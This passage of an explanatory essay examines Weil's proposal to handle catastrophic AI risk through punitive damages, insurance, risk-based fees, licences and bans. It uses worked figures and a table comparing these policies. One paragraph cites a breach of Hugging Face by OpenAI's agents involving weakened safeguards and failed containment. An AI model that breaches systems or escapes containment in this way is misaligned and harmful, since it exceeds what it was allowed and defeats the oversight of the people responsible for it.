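Awards that are too high and too low would average out only if the developer could pay every award. Suppose half of juries would award $1 billion and half $19 billion, which averages to the correct $10 billion. A developer with $10 billion would pay $1 billion in half the cases and $10 billion in the rest, an average of only $5.5 billion, because bankruptcy limits what it pays on the high awards without raising the low ones.

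Weil would therefore require developers to carry liability insurance. But some states, including California and New York, do not let companies insure against punitive damages for their own misconduct, because insurance would weaken the punishment. Even if the law allowed it, an insurer that owed its investors 8% would charge about $833 million a year to cover this risk alone, while Trout's fee for it would be $100 million.

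The damages also become harder to pay as smaller accidents become rarer. If the smaller accident had a 0.1% chance instead of 1%, the award would have to be $100 billion. If a system's first serious failure were the catastrophe, there would be no earlier case in which a court could award damages. Weil accepts that the proposal works badly if developers expect few near misses.

Weil (2026) argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that the precautions against small and large disasters are mostly the same. The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents involved weakened safeguards and failed containment, both of which could also lead to much worse accidents. This supports the view that near misses can reveal larger dangers, but one example does not show how often they will.

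### Risks that no fee makes acceptable

American regulators commonly value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that value, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, without counting future generations. A developer would therefore owe a fee of $80 billion for a training run with a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. In one of Weil's examples, a developer takes that risk for a 50% chance of making $100 billion. The expected gain is $50 billion, which is less than the fee, so the fee would stop the project. If the expected gain were $200 billion, the developer could pay the fee and go ahead.

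Cost alone does not settle whether that would be acceptable. Regulators use the $10 million figure to judge small risks to some people in a society that will survive. If humanity went extinct, nobody could use the fee to compensate the victims. Most of the people at risk would also live outside the country that collected it.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil for AXRP, said that many people put the "probability of doom" from AI above 10%. That figure covers AI development as a whole, not one training run. But the developer of a run with even a 1% chance of causing extinction would owe $800 trillion, more than six times the world's annual output. Nobody could pay that fee, so it would in effect ban the run, and an explicit ban would be simpler.

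| Policy | When it applies | What officials or courts must judge | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-based fee or tax | Before training | The chance and cost of a catastrophe | A rich developer pays and goes ahead |
| Punitive damages | After a smaller accident | The same, and how the accident relates to the catastrophe | There is no smaller accident, or the developer can't pay |
| Licence | Before training or release | Whether the system is safe enough | The safety standard misses an unknown danger |
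| Ban above a set capability | Before training | Where to draw the line | Developers continue secretly or abroad |

Weil prefers liability to a tax because AI risk is hard to measure in advance. A carbon tax works well because every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage, whoever emits it. But two AI models of the same size can pose very different risks, so a tax on size would charge a careful developer as much as a careless one. Weil also points out that a government able to measure each model's risk accurately could decide whether to allow it. A fee would still be useful if the government knew the risk but not the benefits, because the developer would go ahead only if it expected to earn more than the fee.

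Licensing has a similar difficulty, since nobody yet knows which rules would make a highly capable system safe. Weil concedes that neither rules nor liability can stop a developer from releasing a system that looks safe on all the available evidence but isn't. Only a ban on such systems would prevent that, and Weil doubts that the United States would pass one or that anyone could enforce it worldwide. A national fee also would not apply to foreign developers, and a government that built advanced AI itself would only pay the fee to itself.

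A government could combine a fee with a limit on risk. American reactor owners have to buy insurance, but they also need a licence, and cannot make up for an unsafe reactor by paying a higher premium. An AI law could forbid any training run whose estimated chance of causing extinction was above, say, one in a million, and charge a fee for the risk from the runs it allowed. The limit would be only as reliable as the estimates. A training run with a true risk of one in 1,000 could still be allowed if experts estimated the risk at one in two million.
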